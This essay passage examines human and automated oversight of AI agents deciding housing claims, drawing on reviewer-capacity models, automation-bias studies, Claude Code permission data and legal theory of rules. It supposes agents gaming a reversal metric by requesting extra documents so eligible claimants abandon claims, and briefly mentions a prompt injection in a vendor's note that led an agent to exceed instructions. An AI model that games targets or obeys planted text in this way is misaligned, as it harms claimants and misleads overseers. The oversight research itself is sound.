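Green's process also holds algorithms to a stricter standard than the officials they would replace. He cites evidence that algorithms can make more accurate and consistent predictions than public servants, but in doubtful cases he leaves the decision to people by default, even though the agency may never have measured their error rates. Human discretion has a mixed record. Green reports that US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, although child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of an algorithm's errors.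 A fair comparison would test the caseworkers, the agents and the mixed system in the same way on the same claims.

The agency could gather much of this evidence without making claimants wait. Utah's physicians tested the AI on real patients while they could still stop a bad renewal. However, Fierce Healthcare reports that the published results came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should review it. A housing agency could start by having independent reviewers check 6,000 of the agents' decisions before they took effect, which would give a 95% chance of encountering at least one foster carer. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly a month's work for six people.

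## How many decisions people can review, and how well

The housing agency would learn a good deal about its agents by checking 6,000 decisions before launch. Once the agents are deciding 5,000 claims for each hour of reviewer time, the value of review depends on how many decisions people can examine and how many mistakes they notice. Managers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed, when they asked how many people one supervisor could direct.

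### Span of control

Management theorists call that number the span of control. Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, an essay he first published in 1933, argued that it should be five at most and probably four. He pointed out that supervisors tend to count only their direct relationship with each subordinate. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he must deal with each man alone, with each in the other's presence, and with what each thinks of the other. That makes six relationships. For *n* subordinates, the total is

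*n* (2^*n* / 2 + *n* − 1).

Four subordinates give 44 relationships, five give 100, and twelve give 24,708. If a separate agent handled each of the housing agency's 5,000 claims, the formula would give a number more than 1,500 digits long.

The count does not apply to such an operation. Graicunas explained that relationships among subordinates burden a supervisor only when their work interlocks. A British general in the First World War could manage six direct subordinates partly because three of them commanded similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) likewise exempts repetitive work that managers control through output figures. Housing claims are mostly independent too, since an agent can refuse one family without knowing what another agent decided about the neighbours. The work would interlock somewhat if the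 agency split each claim between an agent that estimates income and another that decides eligibility.

What limits the supervision of agents is mainly the attention that each decision takes. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed a measure of this for people who direct several robots:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person spends on that instruction. Dividing the first by the second estimates how many robots one person can supervise. A driver has to steer almost constantly, so one person can drive only one car, while a factory robot may run for months after a day of setup. Someone could supervise five AI agents if each worked for 50 minutes and then needed ten minutes of help.

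Interaction time includes the time a person takes to notice which robot needs help, recall what it was doing, solve the problem and give the command. Similarly, a housing reviewer has to learn a new family's circumstances with every file. Olsen and Wood also found that users often stepped in before a robot needed help because they did not trust it to cope.

Irregular arrivals reduce the limit further. *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"*, a study from the research organisation RAND, treats the supervisor as the server in a waiting line. In the simplest model, a case takes an average of 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours from arrival to decision, where *μ* is the number of cases the reviewer can handle in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. If a reviewer can handle six housing claims an hour, the average claim is decided about an hour after it arrives when five come in per hour,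 but about ten hours after when 5.9 come in.

*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs this kind of delay against the cost of wages. For AI agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the reviewer's fatigue and error rate, and notes that the right number of agents per reviewer differs between goals and fields. The agency therefore has no general ratio to adopt. A growing queue would show that reviewers had too much to do, but they may keep the queue from growing by reading less. Reid and colleagues call this condition "oversight saturation" and warn that it can last a long time before anything visibly fails.

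### How many errors get past review

The number of wrong decisions that take effect is

missed errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *s* × *c*),

where *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *s* the share of errors that reach a reviewer and *c* the catch rate. If the reviewer picks claims at random, *s* is the same as coverage. Suppose the housing agents get 2% of 5,000 claims wrong, and a reviewer with time for 60 of them catches 90% of the errors she sees. The agents make 100 errors and she stops about one.

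Changing one part of the example at a time shows where improvement would help most.

| Change | Errors made | Errors stopped | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| The reviewer catches every error she sees | 100 | 1.2 | 98.8 |
| The agency doubles its reviewers | 100 | 2.2 | 97.8 |
| The agents make half as many errors | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| The agents decide twice as many claims | 200 | 1.1 | 198.9 |
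| The 60 reviewed claims contain 30% of the errors | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| They contain 30% of the errors, but she catches only 15% | 100 | 4.5 | 95.5 |

With random review, the reviewer's skill makes almost no difference, because nearly all the errors are in files she never opens. Raising *s* by one percentage point stops 75 times as many errors as raising *c* by one point. In this example, more accurate agents help most, followed by better selection of claims. The benefit of more accurate agents supports those who would rather spend money on testing the policy than on reading cases. Once selection is good, the catch rate matters a great deal, as the last two rows show.

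Slower reading has the same difficulty. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each randomly chosen claim instead of one, she sees a tenth as many errors in the same total time. She would stop more errors overall only if her catch rate rose more than tenfold, which is impossible unless it started below 10%. Careful reading still makes sense for measuring the error rate, or for claims that someone has good reason to doubt.

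*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates different ways of selecting cases for review in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Many states already use statistical models to choose which cases an experienced official should check before payment. People make the first decision in SNAP cases, whereas agents make it at the housing agency.

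The simulation compared checking the riskiest cases with a method that also uses AI to flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part of a risky file takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there, while checking an AI flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. If 80% of the flags are real, an hour of checking flags corrects about 7.7 errors. In 25 jurisdictions, both methods brought the error rate below 6%, and relying on risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

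Those catch rates are assumptions, but the combined method remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied them. AI flags also cannot reveal a job that a household never mentioned. Used alone, the flags brought only 19 of the 27 jurisdictions with high error rates below the threshold, compared with 26 for the combined method.

### Automation bias

A 90% catch rate is optimistic for someone who reviews a machine's work, because of automation bias. People may act on the machine's wrong advice even with evidence against it, which psychologists call an error of commission. A housing reviewer does this when she confirms a refusal despite a letter explaining the sister's loan. People may also fail to act because the machine did not prompt them, which is an error of omission. The reviewer does this when she never looks for the letter because the agents did not mention it.

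Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

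Training or professional culture may help more in other settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point first identified something on their own and then saw advice from an AI system. The advice led the public to switch to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates look low compared with the radiologists', perhaps partly because participants had already committed to an answer. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not what people overlooked.

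The effort it takes to disagree also affects how well people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. At the housing agency, a reviewer might confirm a refusal with one click but have to write three paragraphs to reverse it. The agency could easily remove that difference. Having her judge the claim before she sees the agents' answer might help more, but it would take more of her hour.

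### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Dratsch and colleagues made almost a third of the later suggestions wrong. A benefits agency would not use agents that were wrong so often, so its reviewers would see mistakes much less often, and people are worse at finding rare things. In a laboratory version of airport baggage screening, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the rate at which people missed it, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Professionals also miss rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

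People might miss rare targets because they become less able to tell a target from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift in how much evidence people demanded and no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from everything else. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

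A reviewer is partly right to demand more evidence when errors are rare. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of wrong refusals and 5% of correct ones. If half of all refusals are wrong, a refusal with the warning sign has a 94% chance of being wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is about 25%, and a reviewer who reversed every such refusal would be mistaken about three times out of four. But if a wrong refusal could make a family lose its home, the agency would want her to investigate even at 25%, and her instinct to avoid false alarms makes her less likely to do so.

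Inattention also plays a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Breaks and shorter shifts would address this problem, whereas correcting a shift in standards would require changing what reviewers expect to find.

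Changing expectations is difficult. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods of improving the detection of rare targets, and only one worked: short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. It also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having each scan screened twice. The housing agency's planted errors may therefore do little to keep its reviewers alert. Constant feedback could even make them less alert, because a reviewer who keeps hearing that she was right to approve will expect fewer mistakes. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every trial.

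Searching a picture for a weapon differs from reading a file about someone's rent, so these miss rates do not apply directly to reviewing claims. But as agents improve, people probably become less likely to catch each remaining error. If the agents' error rate fell from 10% to 1% while the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, reviewing all 5,000 claims would let through 30 errors instead of 100. The better agents would still be worth having, but the agency would have less reason to trust its reviewers to catch the agents' errors.

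### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked for permission before it ran a command, so programmers who used it had to make this decision many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review these requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated AI check blocked 89% of the same commands.

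Testers missed more dangerous commands later in a session. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automated check did as well late in a session as it did early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking how one person's performance changes with tiredness.

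Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little, because they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, about 5%. The errors a machine misses may also be unusually hard for people to see, which is a risk for any system that sends people only the cases a machine has failed to resolve.

The test setting limits how far these figures apply. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen, since approving the command didn't run it. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the experiment to justify a change to its own product. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading routine requests, but weak evidence about how a trained official would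 treat a family's claim.

Data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, people chose which mode to use, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

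An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. It reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", an instruction to tidy a set of code changes, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the agent's request for approval properly has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. Anthropic therefore still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

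Many users have stopped reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) blamed their lack of care on time pressure, fatigue and too much information, so a long record of approvals is not evidence that people trust the agent. Someone who turns off permission requests because she is tired of approving each action has adopted a policy of allowing everything, though she may not think of it as a policy.

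### What a better request can do

Some approval requests don't give reviewers enough information to judge them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, so a reviewer can spot the problem only from the file's history.

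In one experiment, 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a statement of what the action would do, linked to its history, approved 24%, but they also rejected slightly more legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from having the extra information. It was unclear whether arranging it around consequences helped more than a plain log of the same facts.

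Full evidence also raised the median time per decision from 16 seconds to 33. A reviewer could therefore get through about 220 basic requests an hour, or 108 with full evidence. If 2% were unsafe and her catch rates stayed the same, she would stop about 2.0 unsafe actions an hour with basic requests and 1.6 with full evidence. Full evidence is clearly worth providing when she can review every case in her queue, but when she can't, the extra time may cancel the benefit.

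### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to perform a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They evidently read the plans, though they barely read the smaller requests.

That does not mean users catch 39% of bad plans, since nobody knows how many of the plans were bad. A user may reject a sound plan because she has thought of something better, and she loses little by sending it back before work starts. Most single actions, by contrast, are safe and should be approved. To find out whether people judge plans better than single actions, Anthropic would have to plant comparable mistakes in both and compare how many of those mistakes users caught.

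There are still good reasons to expect that they do. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and the user knows more about that than about the effects of a particular command. Plans also arrive less often, so the user can give each one more attention. At the housing agency, a reviewer who sees one refusal at a time may not notice that the agents treat every transfer from a relative as income. If the agents had to propose "count regular transfers from relatives as income" and list the families affected, the director could see the problem at once.

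Directing at this level can also let one person oversee many more machines. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes field exercises in which a single commander directed more than 100 drones and ground vehicles by choosing a "play", as a quarterback does, and making small adjustments. The commanders' estimated workload often rose above the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions. However, completing a mission does not show that the commander noticed every robot that went wrong. Similarly, a person who approves an agent's plan may not notice if the agent later departs from it. In the invoice example, the user's instructions were clear, but text that an attacker had planted in a vendor's note led the agent to break them.

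These results support having people judge plans and policies while software checks whether the agents follow them. They give less support to having people approve each step.

### Rules that hand the decision back

Yan's experiment is a useful test of that arrangement because some participants could set rules in advance. Of the 18 actions that all 113 participants supervised, seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. People who approved every action blocked about 60% of the seven, those who had set rules blocked 40%, and a third group, which had automated screening, blocked 54%.

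Participants individually approved most of the excess actions that went ahead. They had mostly chosen "ask", so 199 of the 245 excess actions came back to them for a decision, and they approved 133. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "allow" and "never" rules together covered the other 46 excess actions and blocked 31 of them, or 67%, while participants blocked 33% of those they decided individually. People who chose "never" probably felt more strongly, so the same rule might not have suited everyone else.

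Before the task, Yan also asked participants about examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later received a request for the matching action under an "ask" rule. Participants approved 24 of these requests. They might have sensibly reconsidered or been careless, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Participants in every group said they felt in control, including those who let the most through.

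Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. These later recruits might have differed from the original participants. However, they do not explain the result, because among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the rules group still blocked 25 percentage points less than the group that approved everything. The size of that gap is uncertain because only 16 of the 94 had set rules. The difference between rules and automated screening was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

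Anthropic's automated check did far better than people, while Yan's automated screening did slightly worse than full human approval. The systems' different powers can explain this. Anthropic's check could block a command itself, but Yan's screening could only allow an action or refer it to the user. It referred all seven excess actions, and the users then approved 46% of them. In both experiments, the software picked out most or all of the bad actions, and people let many of them through.

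The mistakes also differed in kind. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous technical command in a long series of safe ones. Yan's participants read plain descriptions in a session of about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so it is unsurprising that they caught more. Some may not have regarded the extra actions as mistakes. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but posed little danger.

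The housing agency's exception threshold works like an "ask" rule, in that it determines who will look at a claim but not what should happen to it. If the agency already knows that a foster carer's allowance should not count as income, it should write that into the policy instead of sending each such claim to a caseworker, who may approve the refusal. It could also let software block clear violations without waiting for a person. However, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in normal use. When this happens to a programmer, the agent usually tries another way. At the same rate, the housing agency would hold up about 20 correct decisions for every hour of reviewer time, including some rent payments.

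## Whether a policy settles the individual case

The housing agency knows how it wants to treat a foster carer's allowance, so that rule is easy to write. For other claims, it has no answer or has written down the wrong one, and its agents decide those claims anyway. Whether their decisions still follow anyone's reasons depends on how the policy fails. A rule can fit its purpose badly, its wording can be unclear, a target can stop matching its aim, or the reasons on each side can fail to settle the answer.

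### Rules that cover too much or too little

Every rule generalises, as Schauer (1991) illustrates in *Rules and the Rule of Law* with a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive.

The housing agency's income limit has both faults. It excludes a household that earns $2,100 a month and spends $600 of it on a child's medicine, but not a man who has no income and $400,000 in the bank. The income-averaging rule behind Australia's Robodebt scandal was also over-inclusive, since it produced debts for people whose income had merely varied over time.

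Agents that refuse the family with the medicine bill may still be acting on the legislators' reasons. Schauer argues that a generalisation is a rule only if officials follow it even when it fails to serve its purpose. Otherwise it is a rule of thumb. Legislators may want a real rule because it limits officials' power. For example, a police officer who must ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour has less power than one told to "ensure safe driving". But this defence works only if the legislators knowingly accepted mistakes of this kind, and it fails if they forgot about medical costs.

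The agency could let its agents decide when to make exceptions while giving some weight to the value of having a rule, which Schauer calls "rule-sensitive particularism". Narrowing a rule may seem a smaller step than extending it. For example, letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems more modest than using the sign to keep out bears. Schauer warns that this impression depends on which official mistakes people think are worse. At the agency, every exception for a family above the limit also costs public money.

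### Words without a settled meaning

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, in which someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the rule applies.

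Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, and argued that better drafting cannot remove it. People who write rules can't foresee every case, so both their wording and their aims are incomplete. Those who banned cars from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience, but not whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Whoever decides the toy car case makes the rule's aim more definite.

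At the housing agency, wages clearly count as income, but it is less clear whether $3,000 that neighbours raise for a family after a fire does. The legislators may never have considered whether a family should use up its neighbours' charity before receiving public help. If they didn't, they had no reasons on this point for the agents to track.

The agency could define income so rigidly that every payment falls clearly inside or outside the definition. Hart objected that this settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He thought detailed rules work best where one fact nearly always outweighs the others, as with killing. The agency has a few facts like this, such as a claimant's death, but most of what makes rent unaffordable is less clear-cut.

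Even the core of a word may be less settled than Hart believed. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses a reply by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who imagined a working military truck mounted in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the ban should keep it out. Similarly, if an employer pays a claimant twice by mistake and will take back the extra payment, that payment plainly appears as wages in her bank record, but it won't help her pay the rent.

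### Targets that drift from their aims

Suppose the agency tells its agents to minimise wrong refusals, and measures these by counting refusals that reviewers reverse on appeal. The agents learn that many claimants give up when asked for a fourth document, and they start asking for one more often. An abandoned claim is not a refusal, so reviewers cannot reverse it. Reversals fall from 50 a week to 20, while more eligible families go without help.

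The aim was sound and the instruction was clear, but the number used to measure the aim could improve even if the aim was not met. A badly fitting rule tends to fail the same kinds of claimant each month, whereas agents pursuing a target may keep finding new ways to meet it, so the gap between the measure and the aim can widen. Reading individual files may not reveal the problem, because each request for a document can look reasonable. The agency would do better to phone a sample of the people who gave up.

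### When the reasons leave the answer open

Suppose the agency has one emergency flat and two families who need it. One has a baby with asthma and lives in a damp room. The other is a mother and her teenage son who are sleeping in a car, and the son will lose his school place if they leave the area. The policy is to help the family in greatest need. The agents know everything about both families' circumstances, and the word "need" clearly applies to both, but there may be no fact about whose need is greater.

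Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the theory of tracking has neglected such cases. He calls a choice underdetermined when the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought such choices were normal. His "basic belief" was that people usually have several options, each of which they could reasonably choose or pass over.

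Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they are not equal. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it the right choice, but an extra $100 a year would hardly settle the matter in favour of law. More information might not settle it either.

Reasons can settle a choice between such options even when the options share no unit of measurement. Justice has no unit, as Kozlovski points out, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas. The choice becomes difficult when there are strong reasons for each option.

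Philosophers disagree about how people should choose in these cases. Some think the standard is vague and that people can settle the choice by making it more precise, such as by defining "greatest need" as the greatest risk to health. Ruth Chang thinks the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it, and such commitments are part of how people shape their own lives.

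### Why three proposals for tracking fall short

Kozlovski considers three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022) would have systems track only normative reasons, which are facts that really count in favour of an action. This would exclude a caseworker's grudge against one of the families, but it would not help choose between the two families, because the baby's asthma and the boy's schooling are both good reasons.

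Another proposal sets moral boundaries on what a system may do or consider. Designers might forbid a self-driving car from crossing lawns except in an emergency, and tell it not to judge its passenger's destination. The agency could forbid its agents from considering nationality, but they could still consider both families' needs.

The last proposal is the proximity scale, which ranks reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Kozlovski objects that giving each reason a numerical value would require a unit that may not exist. He imagines an officer using software to find the best response to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. The software could calculate an exact answer from weights for justice, deterrence and reconciliation, but its designers would have invented those weights.

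This objection is weaker against a simple ranking, since people can order reasons by distance without measuring it. But a ranking helps only when the reasons differ in distance, and both families' needs fall under the same aim of the same law. Even when the ranking produces an answer, someone has to explain why the more distant reason should win.

The agents can therefore satisfy the tracking condition by giving the flat to either family. The condition rules out giving it to someone who already has a home, but the choice between the two families depends on something other than the legislators' reasons. An official would then struggle to explain the result to the family that lost. If the baby's family gets the flat, the official can cite the baby's asthma as a reason to help the baby, but that does not explain why the boy's schooling counted for less.

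### Which reasons a policy expresses

Veluwenkamp contrasts normative reasons with motivating reasons, the mental states that lead someone to act. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. That belief and desire are her motivating reason, but if it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella.

He argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because the idea comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which was meant to explain why, for example, an addict may lack control. The addict acts on motivating reasons, including an irresistible desire for the drug, but she cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. The distinction between normative and motivating reasons differs from the one between close and distant reasons, because people can be mistaken about their reasons at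 any distance.

A policy most directly expresses motivating reasons, meaning what people believed and wanted when they wrote it. This is a simplification, because legislators may vote for the same limit for different reasons. Suppose legislators set a limit of $2,000 because they believed a family could rent a flat for $600, and rents have since risen to $900. Agents that apply the limit are following the legislators' motivating reasons, but the fact that justified it no longer holds.

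The agents should still apply the limit, but also report that rents have risen. To do both, they need to know what the legislators assumed. Legislators have the authority to decide who qualifies, so passing the law gave the agency a normative reason to apply it. Kozlovski raises a related problem with tracking only normative reasons. A self-driving car might refuse to take a gambler to a casino with his child's college fund, although the decision, however bad, is arguably his to make. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that courts can consult records of how a law was made, while the principles used to train AI models come with no comparable history. The agency could fill this gap by recording the facts behind each rule.

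Veluwenkamp's view also makes it harder to use the reasons a system tracks to identify who is in control. On a utilitarian theory, for example, the harm of an eviction gives everyone the same reason to prevent it, so the reason is no more the director's than the engineer's. He suggests using the tracing condition to determine who is responsible.

### The same answer 100,000 times

Suppose 2% of housing claims involve money from relatives. The agents would decide 100 of these for each hour of reviewer time, and 100,000 in about half a reviewer's working year. If they always count the money as income, the effect is the same as adding a clause to the law that nobody voted for or wrote down.

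With 200 caseworkers, some would count the money, some would ignore it and some would ask a supervisor. This would be unfair to claimants who got a strict caseworker. But the disagreement could also expose the gap in the policy, because neighbours would compare letters and tribunals would see conflicting decisions. When every claimant gets the same answer, there are no conflicting decisions to reveal the gap. Volume also changes the choice between the two families. Choosing the baby over the schoolboy once is defensible, but making the same choice 10,000 times creates a general priority for infants, which legislators should have had the chance to accept or reject.

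Language models seem to vary less than people. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) asked 115 people and four models whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. On a seven-point scale, the average standard deviation within each type of case was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible. The difference was statistically reliable for only two of the four models.

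Different models can still interpret the same rule differently. In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged whether chatbot responses complied with each of 56 principles adapted from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the principles, the models failed to agree on more than half of the responses. These were older models, and many of the principles were much vaguer than an income limit, but the result suggests that switching models could change how an agency treats relatives' money as well as how often its agents ask for help.

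Adding a rule can also change how a model applies an old one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models up to 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification for its own models. In one case, an AI had told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule about regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full set.

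As the number of rules grew from two to 57, the share of cases in which a model's overall verdict conflicted with its verdicts on the individual rules rose from roughly 10–30% to 40–80%. Some increase is expected, because a longer list gives more chances for a conflict. But when the models changed their view of a rule, they were almost always more lenient when given the full set. At the agency, a new rule about savings might therefore lead the agents to apply an old rule about evidence more leniently.

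### Applying purposes and reporting gaps

Defenders of policy can reply that agents don't have to follow a rule's words blindly. Nunes and colleagues tested this using the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. One visitor brings an unruly dog, which violates both the words and the purpose of the rule. A second brings a guide dog, which violates only the words. A third brings a naughty monkey, which violates only the purpose, and a fourth brings no animal.

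Across five experiments with 13 models, a rule's words and its purpose both affected the models' judgements. This held even for stories written after the models' training, so the models were not just repeating published answers. In an experiment with four newer models, the models' ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.91 with people's average ratings. An agent that knows why the income limit exists could therefore probably see why a loan differs from a wage. But in that experiment the rule's words had a larger effect than its purpose, so an agent might still stick to the wording when it should not.

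Knowing the purpose helps less when it is incomplete, as it was for the toy car. The agency can reduce the uncertainty by telling agents how to interpret its rules. A study by He and colleagues tested 12 interpretive strategies, including reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose, on the five principles that caused the most disagreement. Models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no strategy. Rewriting ambiguous rules also reduced disagreement. But agreement doesn't prove that an interpretation is good, since five models can all misread a rule in the same way.

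Examples may help too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written rules can never fully specify what should be done, and that a word like "vehicle" gets its meaning from examples that people extend to new cases. The agency could give its agents 50 decided claims about money from relatives, with the reasons for each.

The best reply is that agents can report a gap in the policy and let a person fill it. When the first claim involving a sister's loan arrives, the agents could refer it to the director and apply the director's answer to every later claim of that kind. This is much like Hart's account of how an aim becomes more definite. High volume makes the director's decision more valuable because it settles so many claims.

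Kozlovski also suggests that systems flag underdetermined cases for people. He mentions a proposal that AI should make no recommendation in these cases, but warns that this could make a system much less useful if such cases are common. The agency could limit the burden by referring each new kind of question once instead of every claim that raises it.

This still depends on the agents noticing the gap, and agents that are 99% sure a loan is income will not report one. The agency should also have them record each interpretation and how often they use it. A director who sees that the agents have counted money from relatives as income in 4,100 claims can object even if no agent was in doubt.

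If the director decided between the two families herself, she might not find a better answer than the agents, but she could commit the agency to a priority and defend it publicly. However, Chang's theory is about people shaping their own lives, and the director would be choosing for others. That is a good reason for the legislature to set the priority or require the agency to draw lots.

### Testing agents on pairs of claims

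The agency can use its altered copies of old claims to make pairs that differ in one morally relevant fact. In one claim, the sister's money is a loan, and in the other it is a gift. If the policy excludes loans but counts gifts, the agents should treat the money differently in these two claims, but not in control pairs that differ only in the sister's name.

Changing a fact usually changes the wording too, so an agent might pass by reacting to the word "loan". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) likewise examines whether components inside models respond to moral content or to cue words. One of its pairs contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save one's public face, and its controls include neutral sentences about the weather in Paris. The agency could describe the loan without using the word, for example by having the claimant write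 that she must pay her sister back by June. It could also include claims that mention a car loan but treat the sister's money as a gift.

Irrelevant details can affect a model's judgments. Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for fifteen, though neither instruction changed how long the models actually had. The instructions had no effect on two of the four older models. But when a character had broken the wording of a rule and not its purpose, Gemini Pro 1.5 found a violation 54% of the time under the first instruction and 70% under the second. All four newer models also reacted in some way. A claimant who asks the agency to hurry might therefore accidentally change her chances.

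Passing a well-designed set of pairs shows that the agents respond correctly to the tested facts in claims like those in the test, which is better evidence of tracking than overall accuracy. But the agents may still mishandle facts that nobody thought to vary, or combinations of facts. For example, a loan may stop mattering if the sister later forgives it. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow 20 single changes to a claim but more than a million combinations. The findings of Liao and colleagues also suggest testing agents with the whole policy and repeating the tests whenever any part of it changes.

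A correct answer also doesn't show how an agent reached it. Nunes and colleagues read a small sample of models' written reasoning and found that few passages mentioned a rule's purpose, even though purpose affected the models' answers. This is another reason to rerun claims with altered facts instead of trusting the agents' explanations.

Finally, somebody has to supply the correct answers, and the case of the two families may not have one. Pairs can still show what the agents tend to favor. If they choose the family with the younger child in 93 of 100 otherwise balanced pairs, the legislature can decide whether it wants that priority before the agents apply it to real families.

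## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

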